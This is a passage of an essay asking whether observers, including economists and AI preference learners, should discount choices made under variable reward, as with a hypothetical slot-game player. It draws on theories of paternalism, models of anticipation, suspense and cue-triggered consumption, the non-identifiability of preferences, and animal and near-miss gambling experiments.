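# Is It Paternalistic to Discount What People Pursue Under Uncertain Reward?

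## The proposal to discount, and the charge of paternalism

Economists commonly judge what is good for people by what they choose. If a woman pays €40 for a concert ticket, economists usually infer that the concert was worth at least €40 to her, and they can add up many such inferences to estimate how much good concerts do. The method requires no theory of the good life and uses existing records. Some AI systems work on the same principle. A preference learner, a system that infers what a person wants or values from choices, statements or other signals, may treat the videos that someone watches to the end as the ones that suit that person best.

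Choices made under variable reward are a difficult case for this method. A reward is variable when it follows an action unpredictably. A slot machine, for example, pays out on some spins and not on others, and the player cannot tell from past spins which will pay next. Lottery tickets also offer variable rewards, as does a social media feed, where many refreshes show nothing of interest and an occasional one shows a message from a friend. This unpredictability may make people pursue a reward harder without making them enjoy it more. Some therefore propose that observers discount such choices, which means giving them less weight as evidence of what is good for the chooser. (This is different from discounting future rewards in economics.) Opponents reply that this is paternalistic, because people may value suspense and risk for their own sake and an observer has no right to decide otherwise.

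### Two readings of one evening

A hypothetical player, Ana, spends her evenings on an online slot game at €0.10 a spin. She plays 600 spins an evening, staking €60 in total. The operator keeps 10% of stakes on average, so she expects to lose €6. She would stop if the expected loss passed €8. Economists would usually value the evening at €8 to her, and since it costs her €6 on average, she comes out €2 ahead, like someone who buys a €12 cinema ticket but would have paid €14.

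Her behaviour also fits a less favourable account. Perhaps the play, including its suspense and fun, is worth €2 to her, and the pull of the game's cues accounts for the other €6 she would pay to carry on. In that case, Ana pays €6 for something worth €2 and ends the evening €4 worse off. Both accounts predict 600 spins at the present price and no play once the expected loss goes above €8, so a longer record of the same behaviour would not show which is correct.

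Ana is willing to pay €8 in total, so the value of the play is €8 minus the pull, and the evening is a net gain for her only while the pull stays below €2. An observer can also discount only partly. One who thinks the two accounts equally likely puts the average value of the play at €5, which is €1 less than it costs. A fairly moderate discount is therefore enough to stop Ana's hobby from counting as good for her.

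### "Wanting" without "liking"

The account on which Ana loses depends on a distinction between two parts of reward. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, the psychologists Berridge and Robinson use "liking" for the pleasure of receiving a reward and "wanting" for incentive salience, the motivational pull of a reward or its cue. Without quotation marks, wanting has its everyday sense of a conscious desire with a goal that the person could state. "Wanting" comes in bursts, when a cue appears or when someone vividly imagines the reward, and stress or excitement can strengthen the bursts. The conscious desire and the pull usually go together, but a recovering addict can sincerely want to abstain and still "want" the drug after encountering a reminder of it.

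The distinction began with rats that still showed pleasure at sugar after losing nearly all their brain dopamine, though they no longer sought food. Some people with Parkinson's disease are closer to Ana's case. Berridge and Robinson report that about 15% of patients on newer drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop a syndrome that can include compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. The compulsions usually fade soon after patients stop the drug, and these patients have almost never described intense pleasure from what they were compelled to do.

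The proposal to discount depends largely on how cues affect behaviour. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes three effects of a cue that has acquired incentive salience. The cue attracts approach, so that some rats nibble and bite a lever whose appearance signals food. It triggers a burst of effort to get the reward. Animals will also work to obtain the cue by itself, with no reward following. In a slot game, the obvious candidates for such cues are the spinning reels and the sounds that accompany a win. Berridge and colleagues call a pull towards something that the person does not want in the everyday sense irrational "wanting". The proposal to discount amounts to the suspicion that much of Ana's €8 reflects this kind of "wanting".

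The theory does not directly support that suspicion. Berridge and Robinson built their account of addiction to explain people with near-compulsive urges, and they note that most people who take drugs never become addicts; about 30% of those who take cocaine do. Ana would walk away if her evening cost a little over €2 more, so she does not obviously have urges of that kind. The theory also started from drugs, which can leave the dopamine system lastingly over-reactive to cues. The claim that an unpredictable reward can inflate "wanting" in an ordinary player needs separate experiments.

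### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers disagree about what makes an act paternalistic, and the disagreement matters for anyone who only wants to estimate Ana's welfare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise serve their interests, values or good. A legal cap on stakes meets all three conditions if it is passed solely to protect players who would rather not have it. Dworkin concedes that interference is the hardest condition to define. If a wife fears her husband may be suicidal and hides her sleeping pills from him, she acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty.

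Other philosophers drop the requirement of interference and look at the motive. As Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* presents Seana Shiffrin's account, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgment for another's, on the assumption that hers is better, about the other's interests or about matters that are properly the other's to control. Suppose a man asks a friend to help him build shelves. She has the time and likes carpentry, but she refuses because she thinks he ought to learn and does not trust him to do so without a push. She has taken nothing he had a right to, but on Shiffrin's view she has still treated him paternalistically. An act can also be paternalistic when both people agree on the goal. Someone who hides a smoker's cigarettes without permission acts paternalistically even if the smoker has said he wants to quit, because she distrusts his willpower.

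Jonathan Quong defines an act as paternalistic when one person tries to advance another's good in a decision the other faces, and does so because of a negative judgment of the other's ability to handle that decision well. The relevant abilities are practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotion. They must be judged on the assumption that the person has the relevant information, which matters a good deal for gambling. If Ana, through no fault of her own, believes that the game returns all its stakes to players, then under Quong's definition it is not paternalistic to act on the thought that she is misinformed, but it is paternalistic to act on the thought that she cannot resist the reels.

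A related distinction is between interfering with people's means and interfering with their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls paternalists weak if they would correct people only where their chosen means are likely to defeat their own ends, and strong if they would also overrule ends they consider mistaken. A weak paternalist may require a seatbelt for someone who really does prefer safety to convenience, but only a strong one would force a helmet on a rider who prefers the wind in her hair. Advocates of discounting usually want to be on the weak side, since they say that the pull was never one of Ana's ends. But an observer who discounts Ana's play because suspense seems a poor thing to spend money on is overruling one of her ends, which is strong paternalism.

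### Inferring and acting

Suppose an economist studies Ana's play, concludes in a private notebook that it is worth €2 to her, and does nothing else. This is not paternalism on Dworkin's account, since no one has interfered with Ana. Nor is it paternalism on Shiffrin's or Quong's accounts, which don't require coercion but do require something that the paternalist does or declines to do. Cholbi (2016), whose view is close to theirs, argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalism, like cruelty, is a kind of action, though we identify it by the psychology behind it. Midtgaard (2022), in *Self-Respect Paternalism*, locates the wrong of paternalism in acts that infringe autonomy on the basis of a negative belief, not in the belief alone.

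A private belief might still wrong Ana in some other way. In *Why (not) paternalism?*, Højlund (2022) starts from the ideal that people should regard each other as equals as well as treat each other that way. Believing that Ana cannot run her own evenings is hard to reconcile with regarding her as an equal. But Højlund takes an objection from the philosopher Enoch: beliefs should follow the evidence, and if the evidence shows that a cue-driven pull governs Ana's play, it is hard to see how believing so could be morally wrong. Højlund replies that moral considerations can affect what the evidence entitles us to believe about people, a position Højlund admits is controversial. *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* opposes the underlying ideal with the case of Connor, who believes Black people are moral inferiors but does not treat them as such. The article calls this a "free-floating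 belief". If Højlund is right, an observer needs to be unusually careful and have better evidence before concluding that Ana is not in control of her play, a requirement that an advocate of discounting could accept.

Privacy gives little protection, though, because an inference can so easily become an act. Suppose the company that makes Ana's phone software arrives at the €2 figure and moves the game off her home screen without telling her. For Dworkin this is a borderline case, much like the pills. Shiffrin would call it paternalism if the company acts for Ana's sake and trusts its judgment over hers, and Quong would if the company doubts her willpower. Cholbi would add that some intrusions are worse than others. Insisting on no birthday presents to encourage a friend's thrift is mild, but disabling the pop-up advertisements that feed the friend's compulsive spending is more objectionable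 because it interferes more with the friend's agency. Shiffrin regards reasoned persuasion as respectful, but Begon notes George Tsai's argument that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it pre-empts the person's own deliberation.

If Ana sets herself a loss limit of €5 and the site holds her to it, the site is not being paternalistic, because Dworkin counts interference as paternalistic only when the person has not consented to it. Her limit is a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own later choices.

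Discounting could be paternalistic and still be justified. Cholbi treats paternalism as a powerful objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Fox (2019) partly excuses well-meaning paternalists, but warns that their interventions are often self-defeating because they undermine the standing of the person they care about.

### The objection and its rival

The objection to discounting has more in it than the word "paternalism". Set out in steps, it runs:

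1. People can value suspense, risk and anticipation for their own sake, apart from any winnings.
2. A person's choice is the best evidence of what is valuable to that person.
3. No true preference stands behind the choice for an observer to recover.
4. Therefore an observer who discounts the choice replaces the person's values with the observer's own.

Testing the claim about suspense requires both formal theory, which can show whether a consistent chooser could pay for suspense, and evidence from measurements of enjoyment and gamblers' own reports. We also need to know how much the suspense is worth to Ana. If she values it for its own sake, but only at €2, the premise is true and she still loses €4 an evening. A defender can add that not everyone wants to deliberate over their choices. Begon quotes Richard Arneson's remark that someone's settled values may include a taste for impetuous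 decisions, so Ana's playing without much thought does not show that it conflicts with her values.

Field data can help test whether choice is the best evidence. If many players also pay to block their own access, or play much less once they learn the odds, then some of their other behavior conflicts with the evidence from their spins. The premise that there is no true preference is philosophical. It is directed against preference purification, which reconstructs what a person would have chosen without errors of information, attention, reasoning or self-control. Critics say this presupposes a rational agent hidden inside each of us. The premise is in some tension with the one before it, because a choice can only be evidence of something. Defenders can reply that it is evidence of how good the experience is for Ana, which requires no second, purer set of preferences. But the conclusion is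 still too quick, because an observer who discounts Ana's play on the grounds that she regrets it every morning has relied on at least some of Ana's values.

The opposing argument goes like this:

1. "Wanting" can grow without any growth in "liking" or in what the person wants on reflection.
2. Variable reward, presented with cues that designers select and adjust, can produce such growth.
3. Under a strong enough pull, a person would make the same choice whether or not the activity was worth its price to her.
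4. An observation that is equally likely on two hypotheses is no reason to favour either.
5. Therefore choices made under a strong engineered pull are poor evidence of welfare, and observers should discount them.

Laboratory work bears most directly on whether "wanting" and "liking" separate and whether unpredictability separates them. To learn how strongly uncertain rewards attract people outside the laboratory, researchers must change the schedule or the cues for real players and users, then compare what people do with how satisfied they are afterwards. Using the word "engineered" also criticises the designer, and whether that criticism concerns the player's agency is again a philosophical question. It doesn't strengthen the evidential point, because a €6 pull that arose by accident would mislead an observer just as badly.

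The step about equally likely observations follows from probability, and it limits what discounting can achieve. Ana's 600 spins are about as likely if the play is worth €8 to her as they are if it is worth €2 and the pull of uncertain reward makes up the rest. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore close to one, so seeing her play should barely change an observer's opinion. The observer should not conclude from her play either that it is worth €8 or that it is worth €2. An observer who gives her spins no weight still has to find out what the evening is worth to her some other way, perhaps from a limit she has set herself or from what she says the next day. If the observer relies on a low opinion of slot machines instead, the charge of paternalism is correct about that observer.

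## Two models of why people pursue uncertain rewards

Economists have formal models for both accounts of Ana's evening. In one family of models, people enjoy uncertainty, so a sensible person may pay for it. In the other, cues can make people consume things they would turn down on reflection.

### Looking forward to a prize

Anticipatory utility is the value a person gets from looking forward to an outcome before it arrives. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, added it to the standard model of choice over time to explain why people put off holidays and keep expensive champagne in the cupboard. Suppose a pleasure begins at time T, lasts for a period L and gives utility U at each moment while it lasts. At an earlier time t, the person already enjoys

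A(t) = α · U · e^(−k(T − t)) · (1 − e^(−kL)) / k

Here α is how vividly the person can imagine the pleasure, and k is how fast anticipation fades as the event gets further away. Anticipation grows as the date approaches, and it is stronger for pleasures that are longer or more intense. The total value is the anticipation plus the pleasure itself, with both discounted at the ordinary rate r for arriving later:

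Value = ∫ A(t) · e^(−rt) dt (from now to T) + ∫ U · e^(−rt) dt (from T to T + L)

Waiting delays the pleasure but leaves more time to look forward to it. Loewenstein shows that people prefer to wait if (α/k)(1 − e^(−kL)) is greater than 1 − e^(−rL), which is most likely when the pleasure is brief and easy to picture. In a survey of 30 undergraduates, the average student would pay 1.78 times as much for a kiss from a favourite movie star in three days as for one immediately. The standard error was almost 0.5 and nobody had to pay, so the figure is only suggestive. The same students did not value a delayed gain of four dollars more than an immediate one.

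Loewenstein's consumer is certain to get the pleasure, whereas someone with a lottery ticket has only a chance of it. The obvious way to extend the model is to multiply A(t) by the probability of winning. At odds of one in ten million, an hour of daydreaming would then be worth one ten-millionth of what it is worth to someone sure to win. Savouring justifies the price of a ticket much more easily if the feeling depends on how vivid the prize is and hardly at all on how likely it is. But vividness is ambiguous evidence of enjoyment, because vividly imagining a reward can also trigger "wanting". Savouring also fits Ana less well than it fits someone who buys a ticket on Monday for Saturday's draw, because each of her spins is over in seconds.

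### A small taste for gambling

Conlisk (1993), in *The Utility of Gambling*, takes a simpler route and adds a tiny utility of gambling to the usual model of a person who dislikes risk. One way to write the idea is

Value of a gamble = E[u(wealth)] + ε · g(gamble)

The first term is the expected utility of the person's final wealth. In the second, g is the pleasure of having a bet at all, which is zero when nothing is at risk, and ε is a small number.

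A tiny addition can matter because the dislike of risk almost disappears at small stakes. Suppose a man has €20,000 and his utility rises with the logarithm of his wealth. A fair coin toss for €10 is as bad for him as losing a quarter of a cent, so he will accept it if the thrill is worth one cent. A fair toss for €5,000 is as bad as losing about €635, so he will refuse it despite a one-cent thrill. He can therefore buy insurance on his house and play cards for small change without contradicting himself. Conlisk shows that a model of this kind can also account for lotteries with large prizes.

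Ana's bets are unfair but small. Her expected loss of €6 over 600 spins is one cent a spin, and her limit of €8 is about 1.3 cents a spin. If each spin is worth a little over a cent to her, the evening makes sense.

One technical objection is that almost any utility of gambling violates a basic requirement of rationality, such as transitivity or stochastic dominance, as Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) prove in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*. Dominance requires people not to choose a gamble when another option is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better. Suppose a woman can have €10 for certain, or toss a coin for either €10 or €9.99. The toss costs her half a cent on average, so if she values the thrill at one cent, she will choose it even though it is dominated.

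This looks irrational only if the options contain nothing but money. If the outcomes are "€10 and no toss" and "€9.99 and a toss", she has bought a toss for half a cent. A defender of Ana can make the same argument. But once an observer may add any experience to the description of an outcome, almost no choice will count as inconsistent, and consistency will no longer be evidence that the person is choosing well.

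### Suspense

A taste for betting does not explain why Ana plays 600 spins instead of staking €60 at once. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, point out that a weekend's casino bets could also be combined into a single bet, but that gamblers would lose much of the fun. In their model, people care about how their beliefs develop as well as about the result.

Suspense is the experience of knowing that one's beliefs about an outcome are about to change a great deal. Surprise is the change itself, felt after it happens. If μₜ(q) is the probability that a person gives to outcome q at time t, the two utilities are

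Suspense utility = Σₜ u( Eₜ[ Σ_q (μₜ₊₁(q) − μₜ(q))² ] )

Surprise utility = Σₜ u( Σ_q (μₜ(q) − μₜ₋₁(q))² )

The suspense of a moment depends on the variance of the next belief, and the surprise depends on how far the belief has just moved. The function u rises more and more slowly as its input grows, so in the model a reader prefers a mystery novel with clues in every chapter to one that reveals the murderer in a single chapter and nothing in the others. In the basic version u is the square root, so suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief.

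Suppose two friends toss a fair coin for a prize. Each begins with a 0.5 chance of winning, and after the toss that chance is either 1 or 0. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so the toss yields 0.5 units of suspense.

Now suppose they play best of three:

- The first toss moves a player's chance from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.25.
- The second moves it from 0.75 to 1 or 0.5, or from 0.25 to 0.5 or 0. The standard deviation is again 0.25.
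- Half the time the score is then level, and a third toss moves the chance from 0.5 to 1 or 0. That has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 0.25 on average once we allow for the games that end early.

The expected total is 0.75, half as much again as a single toss, though the chance of winning is still 0.5. Ely and colleagues prove a general formula for a series in which one side wins each game with probability p and still needs X wins from N remaining games:

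Suspense = √(p(1 − p)) · N · C(N − 1, X − 1) · p^(X − 1) · (1 − p)^(N − X)

Here C(N − 1, X − 1) is the number of ways to choose X − 1 games from N − 1. With p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for one toss and 0.75 for best of three, as above. This formula measures only the belief in one outcome. Their main definition adds the variances for winning and losing, which multiplies both figures by √2, to about 0.71 and 1.06, so the ratio stays the same.

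The longer game contains the same total uncertainty as the shorter one. The expected variances add up to 0.25 in both, because each begins at even odds and ends with a known winner. Ely and colleagues describe this as a budget of variance that a designer can spread over time. The ideal is to spread it evenly, which would give about 0.87 over three periods, and best of three comes fairly close.

The same reasoning applies to casinos. Ely and colleagues simulated 20,000 visits by a blackjack player who starts with $100 and plays $10 hands until she has doubled her money or lost it. In these simulations, the common options of doubling the bet and splitting a pair raised both suspense and surprise. If gamblers enjoy suspense, a casino that adds such options improves its product much as a novelist does by adding a twist.

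The model supports Ana by showing that a consistent person could pay for suspense, since someone who ranks evenings by money plus suspense utility has a complete and transitive ranking. It is much less informative about how much suspense is worth. Its total also keeps rising as a designer divides a game into more periods, so on the formula alone 600 spins could never be too many. Ely and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest subtracting an amount for the time a game takes. They leave the question of whether suspense drives gambling to future work with casino data. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment with a task based on blackjack, in which the theory helped predict the suspense people felt. That is good evidence that the formula captures a real feeling, though people may feel suspense without valuing it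 at €8 an evening.

### Cues that trigger consumption

The rival model comes from research on drugs. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts often use a drug by mistake, that experience makes them more sensitive to the cues that trigger mistaken use, and that they understand this and try to manage it. A person can be in a "cold" mode, where she weighs all the options and their consequences, or a "hot" mode, where she consumes the drug regardless of her preferences.

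Each period begins in the cold mode. The person chooses whether to consume, and also how to live: among the cues, away from them, or in rehabilitation. If she does not intend to consume and is not in rehabilitation, cues may still put her in the hot mode, with a probability p that depends on how she lives and on her past use. Consuming makes her more susceptible in the next period and abstaining makes her less so. Leaving out the upper and lower limits on susceptibility, Bernheim and Rangel write the value of being at level s as

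V(s) = max { u + σb + δ[ (1 − σ)V(s − 1) + σV(s + 1) ] }

The person picks the plan with the highest value. In the formula, u is the payoff from her way of living, b is the immediate benefit of consuming, and δ is the weight on the future. She consumes with probability σ, which is 1 if she intends to consume, 0 if she is in rehabilitation, and p otherwise.

She will consume deliberately only if b is at least δ[V(s − 1) − V(s + 1)], the future value she loses by becoming more susceptible. If b is smaller and a cue triggers the hot mode, she consumes anyway, and this is a mistake. The drug can still give her pleasure, since b counts in both modes, but she would have abstained if she had weighed that pleasure against the loss. If b is large enough for her to choose the drug in the cold mode, the hot mode does not change her choice, and her use is not a mistake.

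Bernheim and Rangel have explained the hot mode in two ways. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002) argues that cues fix attention on the drug and the high, so the person fails to consider other options or consequences. This is a characterisation error, a choice made while misunderstanding what the options are or what they lead to. In the 2004 article, they argue that after repeated use, a cue makes the brain forecast pleasure that the drug will not deliver. That version is closer to the distinction between "wanting" and "liking".

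The 2002 paper calls the result a mistake, rather than a sudden change of taste, largely because of what addicts say and do. Some call a choice a mistake while they are making it, such as a heroin user who rushed out to find the drug knowing it would be a disaster. Addicts also regret past use even when they have learned nothing new since, and a reminder of consequences they already know can stop them for a time. Some take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% managed more than three months.

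This is strong evidence that some drug use conflicts with the user's own judgment, but weaker evidence that playing slot games does. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* uses a dual-self model to extend the idea to risky choices, but that shows only that the theory could apply to gambling.

Ana also differs from the addict in the model because she responds to price. Someone in the hot mode consumes regardless of preferences, so raising the price cannot stop them. That is partly why Bernheim and Rangel reach the odd conclusion that it is sometimes best to subsidise an addictive drug even though people use too much of it. Ana's case is closer to an alternative that they attribute to Loewenstein's later work, in which a person in the hot mode follows a "false" utility function. On that model, Ana still compares costs and benefits, but she counts the pull as a benefit.

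### What Ana's choices reveal

Let v be the value Ana gets from the experience of playing, w the pull of the cues, and c her expected loss, all in euros per evening. She plays if v + w ≥ c. Even if we watched her at many different prices, we would learn only that v + w = 8. Any v and w that add up to 8 give the same prediction at every price.

| Enjoyment (v) | Pull (w) | Highest loss she accepts | Net value of an evening that costs €6 |
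|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | −€2 | €8 | +€4 |
| €8 | €0 | €8 | +€2 |
| €6 | €2 | €8 | €0 |
| €2 | €6 | €8 | −€4 |

In the first row, Ana plays less than would be good for her because she is embarrassed or habitually thrifty. Observers who suspect gamblers of irrationality rarely consider this case, but it fits her spins just as well.

Changing the game does not do much to distinguish the models either. Suppose the operator makes the reels stop one at a time and Ana's limit rises to €9. On the suspense model, she now enjoys the game €1 more, while on the cue model, the reels have become a stronger cue and pull her €1 more. Evidence from the brain can also support either model. Ely and colleagues connect suspense with a study of monkeys in which uncertainty about a reward produced sustained activity in dopamine neurons, but Berridge and Robinson associate dopamine with "wanting".

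Bernheim and Rangel deal with the gap by assuming what people's preferences are in the cold mode. In *Behavioral Public Economics* (2005) they argue for separate models of choice and of well-being, though they later proposed a welfare criterion based on choices alone.

### Goals and irrationality in general

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general version of this result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They had in mind AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, a list of what the person would do in every situation. A reward function represents the person's goals, and a "planner" is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns those goals into a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

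We cannot infer a person's goals from their behaviour without further assumptions. For any set of goals, some planner (a procedure that turns goals into behaviour) would produce the behaviour we observe. In the extreme case, the planner produces that behaviour whatever the goals are.

Choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour may not give us a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, Ana is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. In another, she has the opposite goal and is perfectly bad at pursuing it. In a third, she has no goals. Any correct explanation contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest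 description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a short fixed piece of code, so it is at most slightly longer than the shortest correct explanation. A sensible explanation, in which Ana has a taste for suspense and a weakness for flashing reels, may well be longer.

The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error. Observation alone cannot supply them, so neither more records of the same kind nor a more intelligent observer will solve the problem.

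The theorem is consistent with Ana having a real level of enjoyment, just as two numbers can exist when we know only their sum. Some explanations are still more believable than others, since we have good reasons from ordinary life to reject the idea that Ana is perfectly anti-rational. The theorem also gives no special support to deference, because an observer who takes Ana's choices at face value assumes that w is zero, and that assumption needs a defence as much as the assumption that w is €6.

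### Data that could separate enjoyment from pull

Other kinds of data can help, but each requires an assumption that the data cannot confirm by themselves.

| Extra data | What they could show | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings of her enjoyment during play | Whether she enjoys it as much as other things she pays €8 for | Ratings are comparable across activities, and "wanting" does not inflate them |
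| A loss limit she sets in the morning | What she would spend away from the cues | Her morning judgment is the better guide |
| Play without the lights and sounds, at the same odds | How much the cues add to her €8 | The lights and sounds are no fun in themselves |
| Play after she learns the true odds | Whether a misunderstanding raised her limit | The information changes her beliefs and not her mood |
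| Play with more suspense but the same cues | How much she will pay for suspense | Uncertainty does not itself increase "wanting" |

The morning limit is probably the most attractive of these to anyone worried about paternalism, because Ana sets the standard herself. But Toussaert notes that two classes of model explain why people restrict their own choices, each with a different motive. In one, people expect their later selves to choose badly. In the other, people find it unpleasant just to have a tempting option, so Ana might pay for a €5 limit even if she would never have exceeded it. Her morning judgment could also be the mistaken one. Bernheim and Rangel mention models of projection bias, in which people assume that their future preferences will resemble their present ones, so on a dull morning Ana may underrate how much she will enjoy the game that night.

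An observer can still make progress by combining data that rely on largely unrelated assumptions. If Ana's ratings, her morning limits and her play without the lights all suggested that the evening was worth about €2, someone who still thought it was worth €8 would have to explain why three different assumptions had failed in the same direction.

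## Laboratory evidence on wanting and enjoying uncertain rewards

To show that uncertainty makes a reward more attractive without making it more pleasant, an experimenter has to vary the uncertainty and measure pursuit and pleasure separately. The best-known animal experiments vary the uncertainty but measure only pursuit. In the best-known gambling experiments, researchers ask people about both, but they mostly compare one kind of losing spin with another instead of varying the uncertainty.

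### Rats and unreliable levers

Most of the animal evidence comes from a procedure called autoshaping. A metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish. The rat gets the food whatever it does, yet some rats approach the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, which psychologists call sign-tracking. Others go to the dish and wait, which is called goal-tracking. Both groups learn about equally well that the lever predicts food, so researchers take sign-tracking as evidence that the lever itself has become attractive, not just that the rat expects food.

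In the usual version, food follows every appearance of the lever. To make the reward uncertain, researchers deliver food after only half of the appearances, chosen at random. Rats trained this way typically sign-track more, and more persistently, than rats with a reliable lever. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026), a review of this research, describes the effect as well documented across species. Rats also respond more to the lever when the gap between trials varies unpredictably. Animals goal-track less when the food is uncertain, making fewer visits to the dish.

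Robinson, Anselme and colleagues (2014), in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, tested how far this effect extends and how long it lasts. (Berridge is a co-author, but this Robinson is not the one with whom he developed the theory of addiction.) Here too, the rats did not have to do anything to get the sucrose pellets, which sometimes followed the lever's appearance. Uncertainty made rats approach levers they would normally ignore because the levers were too far from the food or predicted it too poorly. Rats that began with high uncertainty went on responding more vigorously in later phases than rats that began with less, even when the lever had become an almost perfect predictor of food.

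That persistence is some evidence against the idea that the rats approached the lever because they enjoyed the uncertainty. If enjoyment were the reason, the extra attraction should have faded when the uncertainty did. A lasting change in how strongly the cue attracted them would explain the result more easily, but so would an ordinary habit that fades slowly.

Repeated doses of amphetamine make the dopamine system over-reactive in the way that Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction describes, so they are a useful comparison for Ana's slot game. *Amphetamine-induced sensitization and reward uncertainty similarly enhance incentive salience for conditioned cues* (2015) reports an experiment in which some rats first received repeated amphetamine, others underwent repeated physical restraint, which is stressful, and control groups had neither. All the rats then went through autoshaping,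 in which the lever always brought food for some and brought it half the time, in varying amounts, for others. When the lever always brought food, amphetamine raised sign-tracking to about the level that uncertainty produced without the drug. Rats that had both the drug and the uncertainty did not sign-track more than rats that had only one.

This could mean that the drug and the uncertainty act on the same process, and that either alone can push it to its limit. It could also mean that rats cannot physically bite a lever any more often in a few seconds. The comparison suggests a shared mechanism but does not establish one, and it gives no reason to think that an evening of slot play affects a person as a course of amphetamine does.

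Neither experiment measured "liking", which researchers normally assess in rats by recording facial reactions to a taste, such as licking the lips after something sweet. These experiments recorded approaches to the lever and the dish. The claim that pleasure stayed the same is an inference from other work, such as the experiments on rats that had lost their dopamine. The inference is reasonable, but a pellet may taste better to a rat when its arrival is uncertain, and counting bites on a lever cannot rule that out.

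### Other reasons to work harder

The theory of incentive salience may not explain why uncertainty has this effect. According to Heck and colleagues, it predicts the opposite, because a cue should get its attraction from the reward, so a lever that brings food only half the time should be less attractive. Anselme (2025), in *Unconscious will as a neurobehavioral mechanism against adversity*, similarly argues that the theory does not explain why animals become more vigorous when rewards are uncertain. Anselme also co-authored the report of the 2014 experiment, which described the same behaviour as enhanced incentive salience.

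Heck and colleagues suggest that an unreliable cue works partly as a difficulty to overcome. In their account, it triggers stress hormones and noradrenaline, which mobilise effort. Moderate amounts of stress hormone also increase dopamine activity, so the extra dopamine that sign-tracking rats release under uncertainty is partly a side effect of the stress response. They still give "wanting" a role, because they think that effort and incentive salience combine in the short run and that long exposure to uncertainty may gradually sensitise the dopamine system. The amphetamine experiment counts against the simplest version of the stress explanation, because repeated restraint did not make rats more attracted to the lever. But the restraint came before the training and was unrelated to the lever, so it was a different kind of stress from not knowing whether food will arrive.

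Another possibility is that the animals are looking for information. Most unreliable cues in nature become more predictable once an animal learns more about them, so it makes sense to investigate. A dog whose owner only pretends to throw a ball soon starts sniffing around for it. If sign-tracking under uncertainty is this kind of search, it is a sensible strategy, though useless in a cage where food arrives at random.

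Each of these explanations is partly compatible with the case for discounting, which requires that a reward's pull grow without a matching growth in pleasure. That could happen because of "wanting" or because people work harder when they face a difficulty. But the explanations have different implications for Ana. If uncertainty makes her curious about what comes next, she may well value finding out, and an observer who discounts all of her extra effort would be discounting something she cares about.

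Heck and colleagues also report in their review that animals offered a choice between certain and uncertain rewards almost never prefer the uncertain ones. So an animal may work harder at an unreliable lever but choose the reliable one when both are on offer. Economists who infer welfare from behaviour would have to decide which of these behaviours to use. The evidence that favours uncertainty is how vigorously animals respond to a single cue, and Ana's 600 spins are much more like that than like a choice between two options.

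The closest human experiments study attention. Participants search a screen for a diamond among circles and earn points for quickly reporting the direction of a line inside it. One circle is coloured, and its colour indicates how many points the trial is worth. Looking at it can only slow people down. In the version Heck and colleagues describe, one colour is followed at random by either 500 points or 10, while each of the other colours is always followed by the same number of points. People's eyes go to the unpredictable colour more than to the predictable ones, and the effect is strongest on the first eye movement. It persists even when experimenters tell participants that the colour predicts nothing.

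This is good evidence that uncertainty can attract people's attention against their own interests and without their intending it. In some experiments, though, the effect disappeared after the first block of trials, whereas the rats' attraction to the lever lasted. Looking briefly at a coloured circle is also very different from paying €6 to keep playing.

### Near-misses

The best-known human example of "wanting" without "liking" in gambling is the near-miss, a losing outcome that looks close to a win. On a slot machine, two cherries and a lemon pay nothing, just like three unrelated fruits. If near-misses make players more eager to keep playing while making them feel worse, they are a nearly ideal case for discounting what people pursue.

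Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) reported this combination in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. They built a slot machine with two reels of six pictures. On some trials the participant picked a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer did. The right reel then spun, and the participant won £0.50 if it stopped with the chosen picture on the payline. This happened on a sixth of trials. On a third of trials the picture stopped one place away (a near-miss), and on the remaining half it stopped further away (a full miss).

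Forty volunteers rated their chances before each spin, and afterwards rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had picked the picture, they found near-misses less pleasant than full misses but wanted more to continue playing after them. When the computer had picked, near-misses did not increase the desire to play. Participants also thought they were more likely to win when they had picked the picture, though their odds were the same.

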